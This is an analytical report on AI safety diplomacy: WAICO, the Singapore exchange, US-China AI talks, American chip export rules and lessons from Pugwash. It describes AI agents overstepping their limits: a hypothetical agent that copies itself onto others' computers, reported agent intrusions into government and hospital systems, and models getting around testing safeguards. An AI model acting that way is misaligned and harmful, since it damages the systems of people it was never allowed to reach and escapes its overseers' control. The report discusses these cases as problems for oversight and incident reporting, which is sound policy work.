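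Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Sudan, Togo, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed within weeks, on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a foreign ministry announcement in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

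Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement was due to take effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so the date may apply only to the decree.

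WAICO's planned work is mostly practical. According to Klerk.ru, it includes sharing technology, coordinating national strategies, joint research and education, and using AI in industry and medicine. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman promised that it would focus on capacity-building for the Global South, a loose term for poorer countries. A member could therefore get training for its officials or help with a hospital system. These plans do not oblige China or any other member to test a frontier model before release or to let foreigners inspect it.

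Members had met in Beijing by mid-November. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran wanted the department, affordable access to computing power and models, and opposition to the military use of AI. The last request could embarrass members with large military AI programmes, including China and Russia. A body that admits any willing state will probably agree more easily on training courses than on limits on military use.

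### How other countries have reacted

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some international standing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading international institution.

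The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed in July. The article nevertheless warns against dismissing the organisation as just for show, because it could shape how people use AI even without formal authority. It could easily do this through training. Civil servants who learn to use and check AI on Chinese models may later prefer Chinese products and the tests that go with them.

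China has also invited the European Commission to join the AI alliance, according to unnamed sources in a Brussels report cited in Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

The United States and China now both offer other countries partnerships that give safety less attention than access to technology. Pax Silica, the US-led initiative, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit in Washington, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. The initiative was not simply a response to WAICO, since it began in December 2025, before WAICO had any members.

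Countries can join both groups, as Kazakhstan did within a few weeks. A middle-sized country can sensibly seek both American chips and Chinese training, though this may become harder if either side starts attaching conditions.

WAICO has also attracted countries that Singapore's exchange has not. Singapore's fellow ASEAN members Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have signed its agreement, but Indonesia and Vietnam have no clear presence in the Singapore Consensus. Their governments may have seen a more immediate benefit in joining WAICO. If Singapore wants its neighbours to help choose research priorities, it might have to offer them something similarly useful, such as training in testing models.

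### Which meeting is good for what?

| Meeting | Who may attend | Are governments bound? | What it publishes | What had followed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit | Invited governments and companies | No | Declarations and company promises | A network of institutes; 12 safety frameworks by 2025; no common thresholds |
| New Delhi summit | Governments, companies and a wide public | No | A broad declaration and voluntary initiatives | Next summit planned in Switzerland |
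| IDAIS | About two dozen invited experts | No | A short signed statement | Direct briefings for officials; no agreed red lines between governments |
| World AI Conference | Governments, companies, researchers and the public | No | Action plans and business deals | The founding of WAICO |
| WAICO | States that join its agreement | Yes, by treaty, but mainly to cooperate | Founding agreement | 38 signatories and a first meeting |
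| Singapore exchange | About 100 invited experts | No | A long research agenda | A second edition; unspecified offers of funding |

To see how the meetings differ, suppose a safety institute discovers that an AI agent already on sale can copy itself onto other people's computers without permission.

The IDAIS scientists could say within days that this crosses their first red line. Their names would get the attention of journalists and some officials, in China as well as the West. They would not need to soften the message for a government or an employer, but they could not withdraw the product. Singapore's contributors would be slower and would probably disagree about how alarming the discovery was, but they could spend two days comparing ways to reproduce the discovery, detect the copies and stop them.

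The Seoul commitments would put more pressure on the developer if it had signed them. Its safety framework might list self-copying as a reason to stop deployment, and journalists could quote that passage. The commitments would be of little use if the framework did not mention self-copying or the company had never published one. A Singapore exchange does not create even a voluntary obligation of this kind.

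A summit like New Delhi's could reach almost every government with affected computers, including many not represented at the Singapore exchange. It could also help them find the money and staff to respond. But these summits take place about once a year, and so many governments would be unlikely to agree on a text that names the company or specifies what it should do.

WAICO could in principle respond sooner, because it is meant to be a permanent organisation. It could warn its members and send technicians to those that asked for help, which no Singapore exchange is set up to do. But if the agent came from an American company, WAICO would have no American member through which to demand information. If it came from a Chinese company, WAICO would depend on its host to be open about the failure.

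All of these bodies would first need to know whether the agent had copied itself on its own or only followed a careless user's instructions. Testers would have to agree on what counts as a copy, how much human help is allowed and how to run the test without releasing the agent again. Singapore's format suits these questions better than the others do, especially when both American and Chinese developers attend.

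## Does Singapore's position between Washington and Beijing hold?

Singapore could still expect both American and Chinese guests in late 2026, but its position had become less comfortable. The two governments had started to discuss AI directly, so they had less need for a third country. The United States had begun to require licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, out of concern that some would end up serving Chinese companies. Singapore's leaders were also calling for international oversight of frontier models, which neither power had endorsed. The latest exchange took place in May 2026, before most of this happened, so it is too early to know whether these changes will keep any guests away.

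### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to make a second attempt at talks on AI. American and Chinese officials had met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, but those talks did not become a regular series. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials favoured the new talks because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so each side has a reason to seek more information than it shares.

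The first session took place shortly before the presidents' September summit in Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The summit produced the agreement on a continuing dialogue and an incident channel. The table compares what each government said about that agreement and about the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
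|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel between the two governments | The same |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans take part in any military decision AI makes, and AI does not take major military action on its own | AI always stays under human control; no mention of military use |
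| Joint action (Shenzhen) | "Joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination against safety risks |

The American and Chinese accounts from September match except in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI", as The Straits Times reported. The difference hardly matters in itself, but it shows that the two governments can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what they agreed.

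The difference over Shenzhen is more serious. The American version of the point on human control comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's CNBC interview, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). One half requires humans to take part in every military decision, but the other covers only "major" actions. If a warship's defence system shot down a missile before the crew could react, it would break the first rule but might be allowed under the second. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's account as carried by Global Times (2026), is too general to settle the question.

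Trump announced the guardrails at the White House the next day. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, according to KJZZ. This was a change of tone from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But at the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins". Both remarks seem to fit the view of Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), that Washington wants to manage the risks together with China while keeping its technological advantage.

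On 10 November, nine days before Shenzhen, two of Trump's cabinet secretaries had given different impressions of the talks. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that technical-level conversations had taken place but "we don't have anything to announce on it", as IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* reported. Both can be true if Bessent was describing a plan and Rubio the results so far. The presidents could next add detail at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where observers expected them to meet for the fourth time that year.

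### What a host can still do

American and Chinese officials can now meet in Washington or Beijing to compare how they test models. This weakens one of the better arguments for Singapore, which is that the two sides had few other places to discuss AI safety. But the direct talks leave several things undone.

Bilateral talks between Washington and Beijing mainly serve those two countries. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, a channel between the two capitals would not have helped Australia. A Singaporean bank or a Thai hospital could be in the same position. Neither power has an obvious reason to represent these victims in bilateral talks, so the victims need a meeting that includes their own governments.

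The official talks also seem to involve few of the people who build models. By contrast, at the second exchange in Singapore, staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei commented on the same draft as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. An official can promise that a country's developers will monitor their agents, but engineers know which kinds of monitoring work.

A host could also help with details the presidents have skipped, such as what counts as an incident. Researchers at a scientific exchange could write definitions and test them on past cases, such as the 2026 break-ins. They could ask, for instance, whether both sides would want a call about an agent that entered a foreign system but changed nothing. Officials could then use the definitions without mentioning Singapore, so the work would be useful but the host would get little credit for it.

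Finally, the direct talks could stop. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, described the current state of US-China relations as "a truce", according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. If a dispute over Taiwan or chips ended the official dialogue, researchers who knew each other from Singapore could continue some of the technical work. Their work would not replace contact between governments, because a scientist cannot assure Beijing that an intrusion was an accident.

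The official dialogue may even help the exchange. No contributors in 2025 or 2026 could be identified as coming from American agencies. Now that the president has approved talks with China on AI, American officials may find it easier to justify attending a meeting with Chinese researchers. But an agency that can talk to Beijing directly might see no need to go. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, the two governments will leave many technical questions for others to work on.

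### The American chip rule

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department filed a new export rule for publication. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that someone might pass the chips on to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. The rule came into force on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

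The licence requirement has a large exemption. An American company can send chips to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence if it meets certain reporting conditions, but anyone selling the same chips to a Singaporean university or cloud company has to apply for one. The exemption could become less valuable, since Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

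Another part of the rule applies worldwide to data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. They need a licence to provide more than a total of 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are commonly used to train AI models, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Singaporean data centre could therefore rent 500 of these chips to a Chinese developer without a licence under this part of the rule, but not 1,000. Centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

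The American concern is plausible. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States stopped sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Much of this was probably legal at the time, or at least seemed so. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could rent time on them in a neighbouring country. The Commerce Department now says its rules have forbidden this since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier advised companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing power. A data centre operator that relied on that advice may now be found to have broken the rules.

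Singapore's government first said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027. Singapore can therefore ask for changes, but the rule is already in force.

The wording is awkward for Singapore, which presents itself as trusted by both sides. South Korea and Switzerland, which could host similar meetings, are not among the five countries. The United Arab Emirates also needs licences but has a different exemption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in its export system. It does not accuse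 Singapore of tolerating evasion.

None of this prevents anyone from attending a conference. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump on the day it took effect. The American side also combines the two subjects without apparent difficulty. The Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads on the AI talks. If the two powers can argue about chips and discuss safety in the same week, Singapore can probably accept the licences and keep inviting both.

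The larger risk is that Singapore becomes cautious about speaking out. Its companies and universities now need American permission for each new shipment of advanced chips, while its ministers are asking for more oversight of AI developers that are mostly American. There is no evidence that the US government has linked chip permissions to these calls for oversight, but a small country has to consider the possibility.

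### Diverted chips and relocated companies

Suspicions about chips passing through Singapore are older than the rule. In early 2025, reports suggested that DeepSeek might have got restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries there. Singapore's trade ministry replied that it expected American companies to comply with US export controls and Singaporean law, and that its customs officers would keep working with their American counterparts, according to The Star's *Nvidia-Deepseek* (2025). The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws, says ministry* (2025) reported that Nvidia said it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any controlled products from Singapore. Nvidia had a stake in the matter because it had sold the chips.

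The suspicion had not gone away by November 2026, when The Vanguard USA, again citing TechCrunch, wrote that the US government had reportedly wanted to put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia.

Singapore's legal position on such cases is a compromise. Its export law follows multilateral controls, such as those of the UN Security Council. The American chip controls are unilateral and fall outside that system, as the minister Tan See Leng explained in remarks carried in iTiger's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. Tan also told parliament that Singapore's competitiveness rests on the rule of law and its reputation as a trusted place for business (*Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*).

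The government still takes the American controls into account. In February 2025 the foreign minister said that Singapore needs advanced chips for itself, so it has to pay attention to the export rules of the countries that make them (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Two months later, customs officials and the trade ministry publicly warned companies not to use Singapore to get around other countries' chip controls, according to WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025).

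Each power could find fault with this. An American official could say that warnings are weaker than laws, and the new rule suggests that the US government was not satisfied. A Chinese official could say that Singapore is helping to enforce controls that no international body has approved. Chinese trade policy also causes problems for Singaporean companies. In early 2026, a member of parliament asked how the government was helping them cope with both American technology restrictions and Chinese limits on rare earth exports. *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (Gan, 2026) mentioned advisories and outreach programmes.

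Some Chinese AI companies have moved to Singapore or opened offices there. They want to assure foreign customers that Chinese authorities cannot get at their data or intellectual property, according to Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry*. One example is an AI video company founded by former Alibaba executives. American companies come partly because Singapore gives skilled foreigners visas within days. The evidence for a general trend is fairly thin, mostly a few examples and the views of people who work with such companies.

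Such moves worry both governments. Chinese officials lose some control over people and technology that they consider important, and Beijing has reportedly restricted the movement of staff at some AI companies. American officials may suspect that a relocated company is still Chinese in everything but its address. Under the chip rule, a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese for the data centre limit because its parent is in China. A company that has really moved its headquarters does not, although it would still be subject to the licences for Singapore. Data centres also have to check whether people in China own or control a customer, so a company that changes only its address will still face questions about its ownership.

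Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warns that both powers could come to see the city as a grey zone for technology transfers. This would hurt both business and the exchanges. If American officials suspect that Chinese companies are obtaining American technology in Singapore, they may be more reluctant to let a laboratory's researchers discuss the weaknesses of its models there. The exchange can reduce this risk by continuing to publish its results and keep trade secrets off the programme.

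### The September call for oversight

On 21 September 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, joined a call for international control of frontier models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had initiated it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) points out that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and exploited security flaws.

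The leaders want mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment, and they want companies to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should consider creating an institution that sets standards, makes verification possible and brings countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders did not ask for a pause in development. Their call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

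Press reports give different numbers of signatories because some count leaders and others count countries. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are two more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and so did the president of the European Commission.

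The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* says that Singapore was the only Asian country involved, but the article's own list includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Turkey, which is partly in Asia. Singapore was the only one from East or Southeast Asia. So its government joined without its neighbours, and without Japan and South Korea, with which its safety institute works closely.

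| Government | Position on the September call |
|---|---|
| Australia | Signed at the launch |
| UK | Not among the first signatories |
| United States | Not among the first signatories |
| China | Not among the first signatories |
| France | Not among the first signatories, but joined by 28 October |

Eleven more countries had joined by 28 October, including France, Cyprus, Switzerland and Sierra Leone, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Britain's absence from the first list is a little surprising, because it started the AI safety summits. It may have been unwilling to support oversight that the United States opposed, but its government has not given this as the reason.

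Wong made the familiar argument that AI risks cross borders, and he wanted to "bring more countries along", as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported. Teo added that cooperation needs practical work to support it. She welcomed OpenAI's mention of Singapore's safety institute in an article on safety standards.

Tan Kiat How, Teo's deputy, presented a milder version of the policy on 24 September at a forum that a Singaporean organisation holds to strengthen ties with China. He said that countries need not regulate AI in the same way, but should agree on a few practical things, such as how to evaluate models and when to add safeguards. He also wanted lines of communication that stay open during intense competition, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). His remarks fit the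 September call but leave out the new institution, and a Chinese or American official could agree with nearly all of them.

### From a UN convention to a small pilot

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 27 September, Balakrishnan went further than the joint call, saying countries should "explore all options, including the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general aims and leaves the details to later agreements. The UN's 1992 climate convention works this way, and the Paris Agreement came out of it 23 years later. Negotiators would have to work much faster on AI because frontier models change within months.

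He suggested that a new institution could set technical standards for AI, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications, and verify that countries keep their promises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in the nuclear field. Verification is probably harder to copy. At the Singapore forum three days earlier, Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua, had pointed out that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because inspectors cannot easily observe it.

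Balakrishnan was more tentative than the headlines that described his speech as a proposal. He told reporters afterwards that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary and that "at least the discussions have begun". He also suggested starting with scientific cooperation, comparable tests and quick reporting of serious incidents. Singapore already works on the first two, and took up the third a month later.

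On 28 October, Stubb and Støre held an online meeting with 22 countries and the European Commission. Taking aviation as his model, Wong proposed that interested countries start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents, instead of building "an elaborate new international architecture from the outset". They would first agree on categories of incidents and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely.

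Wong's pilot would serve a different purpose from the American-Chinese channel. Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's computers in another country and leaves without damaging anything. If the hospital were Chinese, the US government might use its channel to assure Beijing that the intrusion was not an attack. Under the pilot, the government of the hospital's country would tell the other participants how the agent got in, so they could check their own hospitals for the same weakness. The assurance has to arrive within minutes or hours, but the information about the weakness is still useful a week later.

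Wong argued that governments and businesses that use AI also see failures, including near misses that no current rule requires them to report. The pilot could therefore start without the United States or China. Australia, for example, could report an intrusion into its own systems whether or not the United States took part. But the developer usually has the records that show why the agent intruded. Without American and Chinese companies, participants might learn where the damage occurred but little about its cause.

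### Does taking a position cost a host its neutrality?

One view is that Singapore should have stayed out of the September call. A host needs its guests' trust, and most of the companies that the call would require to test their models are American or Chinese. Rubio summed up his government's attitude in November when he said, "We don't work for the global order." An American official who shares that view might see an invitation to Singapore as a request to help draft rules that Washington has rejected. A Chinese official might prefer to work through China's own AI organisation, where China has much more influence over the agenda.

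Singapore would not have been neutral even if it had stayed silent. It depends on other countries' models, so it has a clear interest in the subject, and its guests know this. Its advocacy also cannot explain why American federal officials were absent from the first two exchanges, since both took place before the call. The call was also an unlikely way to take sides between Washington and Beijing, since neither signed it.

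The opposite view is that a host with nothing to say adds little. Any rich city can provide a hotel and interpreters, and the two powers now hold their own official talks. Singapore's advantage is that it can also contribute tests, draft definitions and a working safety institute. Wong cited the Singapore Consensus as a foundation for the October pilot, so the exchange gave him something to offer other governments, which he would have had to give up if Singapore were a purely silent host.

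This second view is more convincing, but it does not support every position equally. The two powers would give up very little by accepting a common list of incident types, and they need something similar for their own channel. They would give up much more by accepting an international body that verifies what American and Chinese laboratories are doing, and Singapore cannot make them accept one. If ministers turned the next exchange into a campaign for a UN convention, scientists from both countries might have to choose between contributing and staying on good terms with their governments. Singapore can avoid this by arguing for the convention in New York and putting the list of incident types on the programme at home.

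## Can meetings of scientists change what rival states do?

Scientists' meetings can probably change what rival states do, but the best-known success needed participants who could reach their leaders, and leaders who already wanted a deal. In the 1960s, American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting those defences. Scholars differ on how much credit the scientists deserve. On AI, large scientific reports have probably helped governments describe the risks in similar terms. The known links between unofficial meetings and American or Chinese policy are weaker and are based mostly on timing.

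### Four ways a meeting could matter

Politicians who face a technical problem may not know what their country's interests are, so they ask specialists. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) builds a theory of international cooperation on this observation. Its "epistemic communities" are networks of experts who share certain values, a view of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. According to *Introduction*, they can explain causes and effects, frame the debate, propose policies and pick out points for negotiation. This could easily apply to AI. For example, a minister who does not know whether open-weight models help terrorists cannot tell whether her country would gain from a joint limit on them.

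Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases. That makes it hard to know how often experts agree and governments ignore them.

Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, describes unofficial dialogue as a source of new ideas and relationships for official diplomacy, though he thinks many of its organisers do not understand the pressures officials face. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) explains that ideas, and sometimes people, move from unofficial talks into official ones.

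These accounts suggest four ways in which a meeting could affect rival states.

| Way | What it means | What one would see if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed facts | Both governments accept the same account of a danger | Officials on both sides cite the same findings, even unwelcome ones |
| Shared methods | Both sides measure the danger in the same way | Testers in both countries run the same test and accept each other's results |
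| Personal channels | People who know each other can talk when their governments do not | In a crisis, a participant passes on a message and an official acts on it |
| Adopted ideas | A proposal moves from the meeting into policy | Minutes or memoirs trace the policy to a participant, and it was unlikely otherwise |

A policy change that follows a meeting is, by itself, weak evidence that the meeting caused it. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study of whether such talks deserve funding, Rani points out that whatever improves relations may also make the talks possible. It therefore helps to grade the evidence. Adoption is documented if a record connects the meeting to the decision. Influence is plausible if the participants had access to the decision-makers and the decision fits their advice. Otherwise, the evidence shows only that the decision came after the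 meeting.

### The scientists and the missile treaty

The Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries to discuss nuclear weapons. One subject was anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists thought these defences would make a country less safe. If one side could stop 100 missiles, the other could build 200 more. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences could cope better with the few missiles the enemy had left after the attack.

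The Soviet participants did not accept this at first. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista recalls that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Rani thinks there is strong evidence that they persuaded at least one important scientist. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans.

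The large conferences were probably not enough on their own to change Soviet policy. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, gives much of the credit to a smaller American-Soviet study group, which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led on the American side from 1962 to 1975. In Kubbig's view, the Americans at the conferences and in the study group brought about a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position on missile defence. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* also credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government.

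The Soviet scientists had the access they needed. Some knew the political leaders personally or worked under people who did. Soviet officials also attended a meeting of a bilateral study group in December 1967. But there is very little record of what the scientists told the leaders, which is the decisive step and the least documented one.

The two governments had their own reasons to sign. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted an arms control success with the United States. American officials explained the case against missile defences directly to the Soviet side before and during the negotiations. If Soviet leaders had concluded that the technology would not work, they lost almost nothing by limiting it. Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely: Soviet leaders had given up on the technology and would have agreed anyway, or they still had hopes for it and the scientists'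 advice was crucial. She calls the case a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, but those odds fit "plausible influence" better.

The treaty limited each country to two defended sites, and from 1974 to one. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Rani doubts that it did much to slow the arms race, since the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly. Its larger benefit was probably to make later negotiations easier.

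Of the four ways meetings might influence states, Pugwash did best at spreading ideas. American scientists came up with the central idea outside the conferences, then argued for it there. Pugwash also built trust between scientists, but probably not between officials, and there is no evidence that the governments used it to tell each other their plans for missile defence.

Historians are fairly cautious about Pugwash's overall effect. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think it arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant records are still secret, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the conferences' privacy makes research difficult. The favourable assessments also overlap in their sources, because Rani takes most of her evidence from a book by Evangelista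 that Kraft and colleagues treat as the leading work on the subject.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that American specialists played a key part in spreading the idea of arms control internationally, even though they were split into several factions with some common ground. The scientists in Singapore disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they might likewise have enough common ground to influence policy.

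### What rivals can safely work on together

A government may like the idea of shared safety research but still worry about what a rival would learn from it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four risks. Joint work could make AI systems everywhere more capable of harm, could help the rival catch up, and could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the defences of a power grid. A partner could also abuse the access it gets, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

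They then apply these risks to four areas of research, and judge the first two in the table easier to share than the others.

| Area | Example | Main reasons for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | It can confirm a known claim without revealing anything new, though inspectors might see a data centre's security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | It writes down what both sides already know, though each may push for wording that suits its own companies |
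| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre | A partner could use it to develop more powerful or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing models together | The tests can involve secrets or show how to get more out of a model |

Verification is probably the least obvious in the easier group, because inspections sound intrusive. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observers could see enough to check for military preparations, but not everything. AI inspectors would need similar limits. One side might also secretly build a flaw into the verification method so that it can cheat later. The proposed remedy is to develop the method in public and pay outsiders to find such flaws.

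The four risks depend on the topic. Suppose American and Chinese testers want to work on two tests. One measures whether an office agent sends customers' data to strangers, and the other measures whether a model can break into a power station's computers.

The first risk is small for both tests, because a test measures a model without improving it. But developers sometimes train their models to do well on a known test. This would be welcome for the data test, but for the power station test it would make models better at hacking.

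The second risk is that a rival could use the testing techniques to improve its own models, and this risk is greater for the power station test than for the data test. To find out the worst a model can do, testers need techniques that bring out its best performance, such as telling it to "think step by step", which improved models' results on many tasks. The power station test would need the best techniques available, while the data test mainly has to show how an agent behaves in ordinary work.

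The third risk nearly rules out a realistic power station test, since the testers would have to describe how real stations are protected, but the data test can use invented customers.

The last risk, that a dishonest partner could steal a model or plant a back door, arises when testers visit each other's laboratories and log in to each other's systems. It mostly disappears if they only write the questions together and then test their own models at home.

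The data test therefore passes, provided each side runs it separately. Each side must then trust the scores the other reports. Even honest testers can get quite different results for the same model, as Singapore and South Korea did when they tested for data leaks. An American official who saw such a gap in Chinese results might suspect cheating, so safe evaluations may also need some of the verification research.

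The test is useful for choosing topics, but Bucknall and colleagues consider only the dangers of working together, not the benefits, which may be smallest where cooperation is safest. Presidents want to discuss dangers like a model that can shut down a power grid more than nuisances like a leaked customer list. Some of the easier topics are also far from ready. For example, methods of proving that a language model or an agent meets a specification are still "severely underdeveloped".

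### How strong is the evidence on AI?

Meetings of scientists could plausibly influence rival states where the facts are agreed. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and company reports. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, documents from both countries include calls to give users more information about AI systems. The researchers left out international declarations, so diplomatic politeness alone does not explain the overlap.

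It may have little to do with meetings, however. Regulators in both countries could have noticed the same faults in similar products. The researchers also collected the documents in April 2024, before the Seoul summit and both Singapore exchanges. One of the main American documents, an executive order by President Biden, is no longer in force. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of both 2025 papers, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS dialogues, so he has some interest in concluding that such talks have good topics.

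Participants in a July 2026 dialogue gave more direct evidence. According to Tanner and colleagues, they thought views of AI risk were converging across meetings, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the report of the UN's scientific panel. People who attend many of these meetings are well placed to notice this, although they may overestimate how much the reports matter.

Agreement on the facts does not settle what a government should do. The UN panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Leaving them out may help governments to accept the report. The Pugwash scientists, by contrast, argued for limits on one particular weapon.

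The documented cases of countries adopting shared methods are all among friendly countries. Bucknall and colleagues note that the network of safety institutes used British and Singaporean testing software in its pilot exercise. However, government bodies did that work, and China is not in the network. ISO's draft specification for testing chatbots would be a better test of the theory, because both the United States and China belong to the committee. The specification would count as a success if testers in both countries used it and accepted each other's results.

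Personal channels between scientists are the hardest to evaluate, because a successful call might stay secret for decades. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 is official, so it shows that the governments wanted a channel, but not that scientists could provide one.

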